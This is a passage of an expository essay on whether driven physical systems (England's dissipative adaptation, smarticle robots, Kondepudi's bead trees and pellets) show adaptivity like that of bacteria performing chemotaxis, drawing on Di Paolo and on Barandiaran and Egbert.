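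The average heat from a leftward hop is about 4.5 kT. If the average were all that counted, the odds would be e^4.5, or about 90 to 1. They are only 27 to 1 because the heat varies from hop to hop, and some hops happen at bad moments. The general formula of Perunov and colleagues contains the same correction. Where entropy and accessibility are equal,

ln(odds) = ΔΨ − ΔΦ,

where ΔΨ is the difference in average heat, in units of kT, and ΔΦ is a correction for how much the heat fluctuates. In the example, ΔΨ is 4.5 and ΔΦ is 1.2, which leaves 3.3, the natural logarithm of 27. Reliable dissipation counts for more than a high average.

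### Why dissipation need not rise

In the same model, barrier heights can matter more than heat. If the right-hand barrier is lowered to a constant 5 kT and nothing else changes, the particle is about five times as likely to go right first, although it releases no heat by doing so. Over a long enough period, it would still spend most of its time on the left. But a system with billions of particles has so many possible arrangements that it may never run that long, and its behavior may depend mostly on which arrangements are nearby.

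The formula also does not concern the rate at which a finished structure dissipates. The heat released on the way in favoured the left hollow. Once the particle is there, the force does work on it during half of each cycle and the particle returns that work during the other half, so it releases no heat while it stays there.

Some dissipation has no effect on the outcome. A driven system can cycle through the same states, absorbing work and releasing heat without reaching a new state. In such cycles, the average heat and the correction for fluctuations cancel exactly. Perunov and colleagues therefore distinguish their result from proposals that systems maximise entropy production.

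Baiesi and Maes (2017) raise a related objection from biology in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*. They find no general positive correlation between the rate of entropy production and the properties that support life. In molecular motors, daily biological clocks and the adjustment of senses to a constant stimulus, more dissipation makes performance worse under some conditions. This happens because performance also depends on kinetic features that are the same forward and backward in time, such as how readily a reaction runs in either direction.

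Results from quantum models are mixed. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) finds that, in a system with one excited state and two lower states, the favoured state is the one with the history of greatest work absorption. *Energetics of self-organization in a dissipative two-site quantum system* (2025) uses a model inspired by the light-harvesting complexes in living cells. It reaches a similar result under many conditions, but in others the best self-organisation does not need the most work. *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) extends the idea to a two-state quantum system coupled to its environment.

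England can accept most of this, since his equations already include barriers and fluctuations. He replies that a large system has an inconceivable number of possible arrangements. Many of them should be equally easy to reach and equally low in energy, and the history of absorbed work would then determine which of these appears. In 2015 he called this a speculative hypothesis that researchers would have to test in particular systems. It should be treated that way, because although many equally accessible arrangements may well exist, the ones that matter in a given case, such as a pond on the early Earth, might differ greatly in how easy they are to reach.

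### Tests in simulated chemistry

Researchers looked for the effect in two simulations from 2017. In *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, Kachman, Owen and England (2017) simulated a simplified chemistry in which jostling particles could react with one another while a force pushed on them at a regular rhythm. As in the swing example, structures emerged that resonated with the force, and the extra work they absorbed helped to stabilise them.

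In the same year Jordan Horowitz and England simulated mixtures of many chemicals linked by a random network of reactions. The environment could drive the reactions strongly, but only at rare combinations of concentrations. Over long periods the mixtures tended toward finely tuned states in which the driving was at an extreme of its available range. Randomly varying the concentrations would seldom have produced these states.

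Both results support the claim that driven matter can become tuned to its drive without heredity or selection. They are weaker evidence about real chemistry, because the modellers decided which kinds of structure could form and how the force acted on them.

### Robots that settle into dances

For a later experiment, described in *Low rattling* (2021), Chvykov, Berrueta and colleagues, including England, built small robots called smarticles. Each has three links, 5.2 centimetres long, and two motorised hinges, so it looks like a short bar with two flapping arms. The arms do not touch the floor, and a robot cannot travel on its own, but several inside a ring can push and pull one another around.

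The robots moved their arms in a fixed pattern. Chvykov and colleagues treated these movements as the outside force and the positions and angles of the robots' bodies as the system it drives. They then asked which configurations the bodies would settle into.

The prediction starts from the tendency of small particles in a fluid to drift from hot regions to cold ones. Particles in a hot region move vigorously and soon leave, while those that wander into a cold region tend to get stuck. If nothing else acts on them, their density ends up proportional to 1/D, where D measures how fast they diffuse in each place, so a region with a tenth of the diffusion holds ten times as many particles per unit volume.

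*Rattling* extends this to configurations of a whole system. To measure it, the researchers took short stretches of motion that began in a given configuration q and recorded how widely and unpredictably the bodies moved. If C is the covariance matrix of these movements, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how the variations go together, then the rattling is

R(q) = ½ ln det C(q),

and the predicted long-run probability of the configuration is

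p(q) ∝ e^(−γR(q)),

where γ is a constant close to 1 for each system. Large movements do not raise R much if they are regular. A configuration in which the robots swing around vigorously in a repeating pattern can therefore have low rattling.

With three robots in the ring, more than 99 percent of the probability was concentrated in 0.1 percent of the possible configurations. In these, the robots moved in orderly, repeating patterns that Chvykov and colleagues call dances. Occasionally, a series of collisions broke up one dance, and the robots wandered until they fell into another. In a simulation of 15 robots, average rattling fell over time, and groups of three or four temporarily became ordered.

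Two slightly different patterns of arm movements produced dances that hardly overlapped. The researchers then switched at random between the two patterns and predicted that only configurations that were calm under both would last. The experiment confirmed this, and the theory also gave roughly the right probabilities for the configurations that remained.

The robot experiment is the best evidence so far that the fit between a structure and its drive can be predicted, but it supports a somewhat different idea from England's original one. It tested whether robots collect in configurations where their motion is least erratic, not whether the favoured configurations had absorbed more work as they formed. The two ideas are compatible, because robots reach a quiet configuration by being shaken out of noisier ones. However, low rattling, meaning less erratic motion, doesn't imply either high or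 low dissipation, because the motors keep working and slightly warming the floor whether or not the robots have settled into a quiet configuration.

Chvykov and colleagues also note that the prediction relies on motion so messy that only the size of the local fluctuations matters, and that it can fail when energy varies between configurations as much as rattling does. The second problem doesn't arise for their robots because they sit on a flat surface.

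### When calm states win

Theoretical work in 2025 and 2026 has clarified why the prediction succeeds. Energy explains the order of systems at equilibrium, but *Correlation thresholds in the steady states of particle systems and spin glasses* (2025) explains that the physicist Rolf Landauer had shown that no local property can do the same for driven systems in general, because the probability of one state may depend on what happens in states far away. Rattling is a local property, so it cannot explain the order of every driven system.

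The time a system spends in a state depends on two things:

π_i ∝ v_i/w_i,

where π_i is the share of time spent in state i, v_i is the share of visits made there, and w_i is the rate at which the system leaves. Suppose a system visits two states equally often, but stays in one for a second at a time and in the other for 100 seconds. It will spend 99 percent of its time in the second. The exit rate is local, since an experimenter can measure it by putting the system in that state repeatedly and timing its departure, as *Local-global correlations of dynamics on disordered energy landscapes* (2025) points out. The share of visits depends on the whole network of states.

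Low rattling is therefore a good guide when the system visits all states about equally often. *Boltzmann-like occupation of nonequilibrium steady states on dense disordered networks* (2026) proves that it does so in large networks where every state connects to a great many others at random strengths. *A McLennan formula for equiaccessible steady states* (Calvert, 2026) describes the ideal case, in which the share of time spent in state i is exactly proportional to 1/w_i, and calculates the first correction when traffic between states is uneven.

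These results give the theory a firmer basis, but they also suggest it may apply less well to cells than to jostling robots. Enzymes channel a cell's reactions along particular routes, which is the opposite of a network where each state leads almost equally to every other.

### Two senses of adaptation

Biologists usually count an organism as adapted if its features help it survive and reproduce where it lives. Perunov and colleagues want a purely physical definition that does not require deciding where an organism begins and ends. On their account, driven matter adapts as it moves into states formed by exceptionally reliable absorption and dissipation of work from its particular environment. They stress that this involves no copying or natural selection.

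This physical sense of adaptation is legitimate, but theories of mind also need things to be good or bad for the system that adapts. The particle in the left hollow has adapted to its drive, and nothing is good or bad for it there. The same is true of the robots, although their dances look more purposeful. If a collision breaks up a dance, the robots are unharmed and their arms keep moving as before. If the experimenters change the arm pattern, another dance replaces the first, and no robot is better or worse off.

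Perhaps the dance, rather than the robots, has something at stake, since it can cease to exist. In that weak sense it might be norm-establishing, as a candle flame might, but the flame has a stronger claim because its heat helps to supply the vapour it burns. The dance does nothing to keep the motors running. The arm movements do not depend on it, so they are not precarious in Ezequiel Di Paolo's sense, and the dance makes none of its own parts.

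The robots also do nothing to preserve their fit with the drive. Low rattling makes a dance last because the robots seldom get knocked out of it. Nothing detects that a dance is close to breaking up and corrects it, and adaptivity requires that kind of regulation. A system can therefore be highly adapted to its drive in England's sense without having any adaptivity.

The physical kind of adaptation might lead to self-regulation, since organisms acquired that capacity through a long history in a driven world. But the extra steps would have to produce something that maintains itself and monitors how it is doing, and neither the simulations nor the robots did that.

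### A criterion or an account of origins

England's equations cannot serve as a criterion of life, because they also apply to things that are not alive. England notes that his generalised second law covers computers and molecular motors as well as replicators. The formula for comparing outcomes applies to any driven collection of particles that exchanges heat with its surroundings. A close fit with the drive would not distinguish living things either, since the robots achieve it.

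The equations also don't specify what counts as an individual. In the preprint *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, England (2012) wrote that physics gives us no reason to attribute more agency to a bacterium's atoms than to those of the sugar it eats. The "self" in self-replication appears only when an observer decides which arrangements to count as copies. This is a sensible procedure for calculating heat, but theories that tie mind to life need an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings whether or not anyone classifies it.

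The theory is more promising as part of an account of how life began. Natural selection cannot explain the first replicators, because it needs replicators to work on. If driven chemical systems tend to form unusual structures tuned to their energy sources, selection would have had better material to start from. This is still only a possibility, because no experiment has yet shown dissipative adaptation turning simple chemicals into something that replicates and passes on variations.

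England's own claims are modest on this point. In the abstract of the published version of *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2016), Perunov, Marsland and England mention only a "possible analogy" with the way evolutionary adaptations emerge. According to a profile in *Nautilus* (2016), England avoids the word "consciousness" because he finds it too loaded.

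## Metal beads that move toward their energy supply

England's robots had motors that kept running whether or not the robots settled into a dance. The chemist Dilip Kondepudi, the psychologist James Dixon and their colleagues have studied a simpler system whose movements do affect how much energy reaches it. They put metal beads in a dish of oil and apply a high voltage. The beads join into branching strings, which the researchers call trees, that swing through the oil toward places where electric charge has built up.

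### How a tree forms

The beads are 4 millimetres across. An electrode hangs about 5 centimetres above the oil, and a grounded metal ring sits in the dish. When the researchers apply between 15 and 30 kilovolts, charge crosses the air and collects on the oil and the beads. Each bead becomes a dipole, positive on one side and negative on the other, and the electric field pulls it toward the ring. The beads then form strings, each with one end touching the ring. In one run at 26 kilovolts with 60 millilitres of oil, the beads formed a tree about 40 to 45 seconds after the start.

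A tree of beads gives the charge a path to the ground, which keeps the tree at a lower electrical potential than the charged oil around it. This difference produces the forces that hold the beads together, so the tree helps to maintain itself, much as a candle flame does by melting the wax that fuels it.

The dish, like a resistor, produces entropy at the rate VI/T. The power supply fixes the voltage V, and the current I is too small to noticeably change the oil's temperature T, so the rate rises and falls with the current. At 26 kilovolts, 2 microamps and 300 kelvin, it is about 0.00017 watts per kelvin, roughly a four-hundredth of a human brain's rate.

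Trees also repair themselves. When the researchers break one up with an insulating rod, the beads form a new tree that may have a different shape but carries about the same current. A tree laid out with many short branches lengthens into a less branched shape that conducts better. If something blocks part of the current, the tree moves to where more can flow.

Kondepudi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of bead in a formed tree: beads at the tips collect charge, beads with two neighbours pass it along, and beads with three join branches. A bead that comes loose is still a bead, so unlike the eyewall of a hurricane, it meets the strict requirement that a part persist when it no longer contributes. But the tree did not make its beads, so it is further from self-production than a chemical spot is.

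A tree isn't precarious in Virgo's sense either, because the beads form a tree again after it is broken up. In this respect it is more like a convection cell, which also re-forms after a disturbance, than like a hurricane.

### Why the trees swing

Trees can swing back and forth steadily for hours, although we might expect them to move as close to the electrode as possible and stay there, since charge is densest near it. De Bari, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Oscillatory dynamics of an electrically driven dissipative structure*, explain the swinging by the charge that a tree removes. The tip of the tree drains charge from the nearby oil faster than the electrode replaces it. Places further away then hold more charge and attract the tip, which drains them while the first place recovers.

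Their model tracks the charge y at each point along a line. In slightly simplified notation,

dy/dt = σ(C − y) − ay/(d² + b).

The first term on the right is the supply. C is the most charge the point can hold, and σ sets how quickly it refills. The second term is the loss through the tree, which is greatest when the distance d to the tip is small. The constants a and b set the strength of the loss and keep it finite at the tip.

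In one of their simulations, σ, a and b are all 1. With these values, if the tip stayed still, the charge directly beneath it would settle at C/2 and the charge three units away at about 0.91C. In the model, this pocket of low charge around the tip starts the tree swinging only if the overall level of charge is above a threshold.

The model predicted that a tree would carry less current on average if a magnet held its tip at the point nearest the electrode than if it swung freely. De Bari and colleagues found this in four comparisons. On a scale where 1 was the highest current recorded, the average was 0.51 for the swinging tree and 0.35 for the held tree. In another experiment, they held the tip near the end of its swing for about 100 seconds, which let charge build up elsewhere. When they released it, the tip reached an average peak speed of 8.3 millimetres per second, compared with 6.8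 in its later swings.

These comparisons leave out most of the current in the dish, because the researchers first subtracted an estimate of the current that reaches the ring through the air and oil without passing through the tree. In an earlier measurement, a tree added only about 0.2 microamps to a background current of 10.5 microamps. If the proportions were similar here, swinging raised the total current by less than 1 percent. The trees clearly move toward charge, but they account for little of the entropy that the whole apparatus produces.

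### Two trees with one supply

If something pulls on a person's jaw while they are speaking, the upper lip immediately moves to make up for what the lower lip cannot do, and the person still completes the sound. Researchers call this *reciprocal compensation*. In *Functional Interdependence in Coupled Dissipative Structures*, De Bari, Paxton and colleagues (2021) tested whether two trees would do something similar.

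The researchers arranged five beads by hand into each of two trees and connected the trees to separate ground electrodes to measure the current through each. The first tree had a chrome bead at its tip, which a magnet could attract. After a warm-up, both trees swung freely for ten minutes. The researchers then raised the magnet to hold the first tree away from the electrode for another ten minutes.

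When the bases of the trees were about 2 centimetres apart, the second tree carried more current after the magnet immobilised the first. It also swung about half a millimetre wider and moved about half a millimetre closer to the electrode. At about 6 centimetres the rise in current was not quite statistically significant, and at 10 centimetres the current did not rise. A simulation in which two beads drew on the same distribution of charge gave a similar pattern.

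The researchers ran only four trials at each distance, although the effect at 2 centimetres was large compared with the variation between trials. They also reported the currents on a standardised scale, so it is impossible to tell how much of the first tree's lost current the second tree recovered.

They interpret the result as coordination toward a shared goal, the highest possible rate of entropy production. But the mechanism they describe does not require a goal. The charge that the first tree no longer removes stays on the oil, where the second tree can collect it. Another group's model of a rusty bucket, which they cite, shows similar compensation in a simpler system. Suppose water runs steadily into a bucket and leaks out through two equal holes. If someone plugs one hole, the water rises until the other carries the whole flow. This happens when the water is four times as deep, because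 the speed of a leak grows with the square root of the depth. The second hole compensates for the first, but we would not normally describe the two as working together.

De Bari and colleagues use the bucket to argue that some biological coordination may need no explicit control. That is a reasonable suggestion about lips and fingers, but it also means that compensation is weak evidence of a goal, whether in a tree of beads or in an animal.

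### Pellets that gather and swim

In the group's chemical system, small, irregular pellets of benzoquinone, a slowly dissolving solid, float on water. As a pellet dissolves, it changes the surface tension around it, and the uneven pull moves it across the surface. Over a few minutes, several pellets tend to gather and move as a unit, which the researchers call a flock. The flock persists even as individual pellets join and leave it.

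Flocks tend to move toward water that contains less dissolved benzoquinone, where the pellets dissolve faster. The dissolution rate is proportional to C₀ − C, where C is the concentration in the water and C₀ is the concentration at which no more will dissolve. Entropy production rises with this rate. Flocks also move toward a hot probe and away from a cold one, probably because warmth speeds up dissolving.

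A flock can respond to influences that hardly affect a single pellet. The researchers put some iron in one pellet and placed a magnet high enough above the dish that the pellet still swam freely through most of the dish when alone. When other pellets joined it, the whole flock moved under the magnet and stayed there. Kondepudi and colleagues compare this with organisms' sensitivity to weak signals such as light.

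The trees respond to weak influences too. Chrome beads ended up about one position further out along the branches in ten runs with a magnet beneath the dish than in ten runs without one. The magnet was too weak to move a chrome bead while the voltage was off. The statistical test treats each bead as a separate observation, which probably overstates the evidence because beads in the same run affect one another.

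The pellets are hard to reconcile with the idea that these systems move in order to survive. Unlike a tree, which is held together by the current, a pellet is destroyed as it dissolves. If a flock moves from half-saturated water to fresh water, its pellets dissolve twice as fast, which raises entropy production but makes them last only about half as long.

### Between matter and organisms

Kondepudi and colleagues call the bead system a "missing link" between dissipative structures and organisms. Earlier examples, such as convection cells and oscillating chemical reactions, showed how form and rhythm could arise without life, but they did not move toward the energy that sustained them. The researchers think that similar systems may have preceded the first organisms. They also accept that their systems do not self-replicate the way organisms do.

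The researchers use the bead trees to argue that organisms are dissipative structures rather than machines. They borrow the term *fractionable* from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen for a system in which each part has its own fixed job. An engineer who understands the parts of such a system can assemble it. A bead tree is different because many shapes carry the same current, and a shape copied by hand may rearrange itself when the voltage is turned on. A machine that changes spontaneously has usually broken.

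In *Bio-analog dissipative structures and principles of biological behavior* (2024), De Bari, Kondepudi and colleagues trace part of this view to the biologist Erwin Bauer, who held that a physics of life must explain behaviour as well as form. They conclude that non-living dissipative structures can maintain themselves, adapt and pursue ends in ways analogous to those of organisms.

The comparison with machines shows only that a system can settle into working arrangements that nobody designed. But people designed the dish, the electrodes and the power supply, and the trees work only with them. A bacterium also depends on surroundings it did not make, but it makes the enzymes and membrane it needs to use them.

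The group has since moved toward systems with more internal processes. *Foraging Dynamics and Entropy Production in a Simulated Proto-Cell* (De Bari, Kondepudi and Dixon, 2022) models a swimmer that moves along a line and collects resources, which drive a network of reactions inside it, roughly analogous to metabolism. The swimmer is a better model of an organism than a string of beads, but it exists only as a simulation.

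### The principle of maximum entropy production

The researchers explain the trees' behaviour by the principle of maximum entropy production, which holds that a system kept away from equilibrium tends toward the states in which it produces entropy fastest. The principle goes well beyond the second law, which does not set a rate of entropy production.

An ordinary electrical resistor is a counterexample, as Kondepudi and colleagues acknowledge. It can settle into a state that produces entropy more slowly than the state it started in. Suppose a 10-ohm resistor at 300 kelvin has a constant 10 volts across it. It carries 1 amp and dissipates 10 watts, so it produces entropy at 10/300, or about 0.033, watts per kelvin. If it warms to 330 kelvin and its resistance rises to 11 ohms, the current falls to 0.91 amps and entropy production falls to about 0.028 watts per kelvin.

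Prigogine had found the opposite tendency close to equilibrium. Where flows are proportional to the forces that drive them, the steady state has the lowest rate of entropy production that the conditions allow. De Bari and colleagues therefore restrict the maximum principle to systems in which flows and forces are not proportional, and suspect that further conditions are necessary. Until someone specifies those conditions independently, the principle risks being circular, because we could identify the systems it applies to only by observing that they follow it.

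The answer can also depend on which part of the apparatus we count. *Self-Assembled Wiggling Nano-Structures and the Principle of Maximum Entropy Production* describes how carbon nanotubes in a fluid form conducting patterns under a voltage.

 In this nanotube experiment, a fixed resistor sat in series with the fluid. Let R be the resistance of the fluid, R₀ that of the resistor and V the total voltage. The fluid then dissipates power at the rate

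P = V²R/(R + R₀)²,

which is highest when R equals R₀. The nanotubes tended toward arrangements near this maximum. But the fluid and resistor together dissipate V²/(R + R₀), which is highest when R is zero, and the system never got there. So the experiment supports the principle for the fluid and contradicts it for the circuit.

Even for the trees, De Bari and colleagues cannot tell whether the rate has reached its maximum, because the beads have a practically unlimited number of possible arrangements. They claim only that particular changes led to higher rates. Kondepudi and colleagues are also largely agnostic about whether the principle drives evolution.

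### Does the tree act to persist?

Kondepudi's group has suggested that a tree of metal beads behaves so as to persist. An analysis in the journal *Adaptive Behavior* considers another description, in which the tree only moves toward states with more current and persists as a side effect.

The analysis treats the rate of entropy production as a landscape in which each arrangement of the beads has a height given by its rate, and the tree tends to move uphill. A tree that carries more current is usually also more stable, so the slope can serve as a proxy for what helps the tree survive. Similarly, an animal that likes sweet food responds to the taste but usually gets energy from the food.

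Responding to a proxy of this kind could be a simple form of norm-following, but only if the system is an individual whose own organisation directs its response. Otherwise, the movement benefits the tree only because of how someone built the apparatus. This condition extends a requirement from Barandiaran and Egbert's model of a minimal agent, that what makes states good or bad for a system should affect how it behaves.

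The analysis applies this requirement by distinguishing *endogenous* variables, which affect the tree and are affected by it, from *exogenous* variables, which affect the tree but are not affected by it. An endogenous variable can lie outside the tree. The charge on the oil is endogenous, for example, because the tree drains it and then moves in response. The voltage of the power supply, the size of the dish and the viscosity of the oil are exogenous. A tree is autonomous to the extent that endogenous variables cause its pursuit of current to help it persist.

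The analysis leaves open whether the trees pass this test. There is a good reason to think that they mostly fail it, which is that more current helps a tree only because the power supply keeps the voltage constant. Suppose the researchers replaced the supply with a charged capacitor, a device that holds a limited amount of charge. Its voltage would fall by about 63 percent in a time

t = RC,

where R is the resistance of the path through the dish and C is the capacitance. A tree that halved this resistance would drain the capacitor twice as fast. It would presumably still move toward charge, but now the movement would hasten the loss of the voltage that holds it together. The pellets, which dissolve faster in the water they swim toward, are already in this position.

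A defender could fairly reply that animals also depend on conditions they don't control. A taste for sugar is useful where sugar is scarce and harmful where it is plentiful, so a proxy need not work everywhere. But an animal can stop eating when it is full, whereas nothing in a bead tree responds to the difference between current that sustains it and current that is using up its supply.

The charge-depletion model supports the same conclusion. It reproduces the swinging with electrical forces and the drag of the oil, and none of its equations contains a term for survival or entropy production. The tree's behaviour gives us no reason to attribute a goal to it, although the absence of such terms alone does not prove that it has none, since a complete physical description of an animal might not include goals either.

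The trees can change shape to get around an obstacle and search the dish for charge, whereas Deacon's autogen can do little besides rebuild itself. The *Adaptive Behavior* analysis suggests that organisms combine this responsiveness with constraints of their own that direct it toward their survival.

### Whether organisms hold back

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that only organisms act on their own behalf and for their own reasons. Like Deacon, they think flames and storms dissipate energy as fast as possible, while organisms dissipate it more slowly than they could. If this is right, restraint could separate organisms from other dissipative structures.

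Flames and storms dissipate energy as fast as possible only in a limited sense. A candle flame burns wax only as fast as the wick supplies it, although the same wax would burn much faster as a fine spray. Most hurricanes also stay below their theoretical maximum strength. These systems dissipate energy as fast as their circumstances allow, but if a system's circumstances include its own structure, the same is true of everything, including organisms.

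Metabolism provides evidence that organisms limit how much energy they dissipate. *How and why kinetics, thermodynamics, and chemistry induce the logic* notes that cells turn nutrients into new cell components with a high yield. When they metabolise glucose, they produce only slightly more entropy than the second law requires. This suggests that evolution has favoured making cells over dissipating energy. England's *E. coli* seemed to dissipate more relative to the minimum, but he was calculating a different bound for a bacterium growing at full speed.

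By contrast, Kondepudi and colleagues argue that when two competing species are otherwise alike, the one that gets and consumes more energy is more likely to survive. They grant that it also seems reasonable to expect the species that wastes less to have an advantage.

The two expectations are compatible, because one is about how fast a cell dissipates energy and the other is about how much it wastes per unit of food. Suppose one bacterium takes in 10 units of usable energy a second, builds 6 into new cells and dissipates 4. Another takes in 3, builds 1 into new cells and dissipates 2. The first wastes a smaller share of its food but dissipates energy twice as fast. High yields therefore show that cells are efficient, but don't show that they dissipate energy slowly.

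Slow consumption is not unique to organisms either. The candle burns 6 grams an hour, while a fasting adult using 136 watts and burning only fat, which yields about 37 kilojoules per gram, consumes about 13.

Many organisms, unlike flames, change their rate of energy use according to their needs. A hibernating animal lowers its metabolism when food is scarce and raises it again later, although its fat could release energy much faster all winter. A flame weakens when its fuel runs low, but only because less fuel reaches it. So the useful part of the claim about restraint concerns control of the rate, which a system could have while dissipating a great deal of energy.

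## The bacterium and the condition of adaptivity

A bacterium has no nervous system, but like a hibernating animal, it changes its behaviour as conditions get worse. The best-understood example is *chemotaxis*, movement toward some chemicals and away from others.

*Twists and turns* (Armitage, 2024), a biochemist's review of forty years of research on bacterial swimming, recounts how Antonie van Leeuwenhoek first described bacteria in 1676. He thought they were alive because they moved rapidly and seemed to have a purpose, whereas lifeless particles of the same size only jiggle. The condition of adaptivity is meant to make that impression of purpose precise.

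### How *E. coli* finds food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating several helical filaments called flagella. *The type IV pilus steering committee* (2025) describes two kinds of movement that the biophysicist Howard Berg found when he tracked swimming cells in the 1970s. When the flagellar motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell along in a smooth *run*. When motors switch to clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell *tumbles* and ends up facing a new direction. In still, uniform water, a run lasts about a second on average and a tumble about a tenth of a second, according to *Run-and-tumble particles learning chemotaxis* (2025).

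The cell is too small to compare the amount of sugar at its two ends, and collisions with water molecules constantly knock it off course. Armitage explains that the cell instead compares the present concentration with that of a few seconds ago. *E. coli* is about 2 micrometres long, so a run of 20 micrometres covers ten times as much of the gradient as its body does.

The comparison depends on a short chain of proteins:

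1. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind to particular chemicals. When an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate binds, the receptors become less active.
2. Active receptors cause an enzyme, CheA, to attach phosphate to a small protein, CheY. Less active receptors therefore leave the cell with less of this altered CheY.
3. Altered CheY drifts to the motors and makes them turn clockwise. With less of it, the cell tumbles less often and its runs last longer.
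4. Two more enzymes, CheR and CheB, add and remove small chemical tags called methyl groups on the receptors. More tags make a receptor more active. The enzymes adjust the number of tags until the receptors return to their usual level of activity, even if the attractant is still there.

The bacterium responds immediately to a sudden dose of nutrient, but *Rate thresholds in cell signaling have functional and phenotypic consequences* (2023) reports that its tumbling rate returns to the starting level within a few seconds. The tags change more slowly than the receptors respond, so they reflect conditions a moment earlier. *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network* (2025) describes this delay as a short-term memory.

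A simplified equation shows what the memory does. Let c be the concentration now and m the concentration to which the tags have adjusted the receptors. If m moves toward c over a time τ, then

dm/dt = (c − m)/τ.

Suppose the cell tumbles less often as c − m rises. In uniform water, m catches up with c and the difference falls to zero. If the cell swims where c rises at a steady rate g, m lags behind by gτ, so the difference measures how fast conditions are improving. With a delay τ of 3 seconds and a rate g of 1 unit per second, the difference is 3 units. Runs toward food therefore last longer than runs away from it, and the cell drifts toward food even though its direction after each tumble is largely random.

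### Better and worse for a living system

Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that self-production cannot explain why this drift is good for the bacterium. Under the definition of autopoiesis, a network either produces itself or does not. A starving cell meets the definition as fully as a well-fed one until it stops producing itself. Self-production therefore distinguishes existing from not existing, but it does not explain how one living cell can be worse off than another or in danger.

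Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, find the same difficulty in older models that draw a sharp boundary around the states in which an organism can live. The only norm in such a model is to stay inside the boundary, so the model cannot represent a failure that the organism can reverse.

Di Paolo's solution was to add adaptivity. On his definition, a system is adaptive if it can, in some circumstances, regulate its own states and its relation to its environment, with two results when those states come close enough to the boundary of viability:

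- The system distinguishes tendencies that would take it toward the boundary from tendencies that would take it away, and acts on the difference.
- As a result, it turns the first kind of tendency into the second, or brings it closer to the second, so that its future states do not arrive at the boundary still heading outward.

The words "in some circumstances" allow for failure. A bacterium in water with no food will swim and tumble until it starves, but it can still be adaptive. The definition covers both a system's present state and the direction in which it is heading, so things can be going badly for a cell long before it dies.

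Suppose a bacterium needs a minimum amount of usable energy to keep rebuilding itself. Swimming into water with fewer nutrients brings it closer to that minimum. Its receptors respond to the falling nutrient concentration, it tumbles, and it may then swim in a direction where the concentration rises.

A cooling flame approaches the point at which it goes out, but nothing in it detects the cooling and changes the burning in response. A hurricane over cold water weakens but does not change its behavior to find warmer water. A chemical spot moves toward food only as a side effect of growth. A bead tree moves toward electric charge in the same way whether the current is sustaining it or using up its supply.

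Of these exclusions, the spot's is the hardest to justify, because its movement does help it survive. Whether it "distinguishes" good tendencies from bad ones depends on how much internal machinery a system needs to count as distinguishing them.

### A model metabolism with degrees of danger

Di Paolo left some terms open, including how close to the boundary is close enough. Barandiaran and Egbert built a model that puts numbers on them. It has two variables: F, the concentration of food, and A, the concentration of everything that makes up the cell's metabolism, treated as one self-producing chemical. The reactions are

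2A + F ⇌ 3A

A → waste.

With the values they chose for the reaction rates, A changes at the rate

dA/dt = 0.5FA² − 0.075A³ − A.

The first term is the production of A from food, the second is the reverse reaction, and the third is decay. When F is 1.4, the rate is zero at three values of A: 0, 1.76 and 7.57. The middle value is a threshold. A cell that starts above it settles at 7.57, and one that starts below it falls to zero.

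For A to hold steady above zero, the terms must balance after we divide through by A:

0.075A² − 0.5FA + 1 = 0.

This quadratic has a real solution only if 0.25F² is at least 0.3, so F must be at least about 1.1. With less food than that, the cell eventually dies however much A it starts with. The cell's chemistry and the food around it therefore determine the limits of its viability, and the modellers did not have to specify them separately.

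Barandiaran and Egbert divide the possible combinations of A and F into regions:

- In the *viable* region, the cell will survive if the food supply stays as it is.
- In the *precarious* region, it is alive but will die unless the food supply improves.
- In the *terminal* region, it is alive but will die whatever happens, because food cannot reach its metabolism fast enough to save it.
- In the *dead* region, A is zero.

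For a cell with A at 5 and F at 1, the equation gives a rate of −1.9, so the cell is running down. If F rises to 1.4 immediately, the rate becomes +3.1 and the cell recovers, but it cannot recover if F rises to 1.4 only after A has fallen below 1.76.

For every precarious state, the researchers then calculate the smallest steady increase in food that would bring the cell back to the viable region in time. They call the set of these values the *normative field*, and use it to measure how much worse one precarious state is than another. The required increase is small for a cell with little food but plenty of A, and large for one that is short of both.

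In the last step, they let the cell move. They placed it on a surface where food thinned out from a central peak and had it run when food was increasing and tumble when it was decreasing, with some random error. They count behaviour as norm-following if its effects correlate positively with the normative field. In three sample runs, one cell died even though it was following the norm near the end by moving toward food, another survived despite twice breaking the norm by swimming the wrong way, and the third also survived.

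Barandiaran and Egbert admit that behaviour and metabolism remain disconnected in the model. The cell's swimming responds to F but not to A. This simple rule works because more food is always better in the model's world, so the cell follows its norms blindly. They suggest that full agency may require the processes that set the norms to also affect the behaviour. The test for endogenous control of bead trees extends this requirement. They also grant that a single self-producing reaction may be too little to count as an individual.

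### Bacteria that swim toward what they cannot eat

In real bacteria, too, swimming may be disconnected from metabolism. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) summarises experiments that the biochemist Julius Adler published in 1969 on what attracts *E. coli*. The bacteria swam toward some chemicals that they could not metabolise, but were not attracted to others that they used extensively. Certain mutants could still metabolise a chemical but no longer swam toward it. Adler concluded that metabolising a chemical was neither necessary nor sufficient for chemotaxis toward it, and for decades most researchers treated the swimming as independent of metabolism.

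Thompson describes adaptivity as the ability to monitor and regulate self-production itself. This makes chemotaxis an awkward standard example, because a receptor that binds an indigestible chemical monitors the water outside the cell rather than the cell's self-production. The cell would follow that chemical even away from food.

A defender can reply that the receptors respond to chemicals that usually matter to survival, because natural selection favoured cells with such receptors. This explains well why chemotaxis works, but it fits better with a rival theory of norms, associated with the philosopher Ruth Millikan, in which a trait's function depends on what selection favoured in the past. Barandiaran and Egbert wanted to derive norms from how an organism works now.

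Later experiments support the defenders more strongly. In the soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the metabolism of one attractant stops the cells from moving toward that attractant but not toward others, and indigestible chemicals that closely resemble food do not attract them. *E. coli* moves toward oxygen only if it can use the oxygen, and one group saw it move toward glycerol, which Adler had found to be a food but not an attractant.

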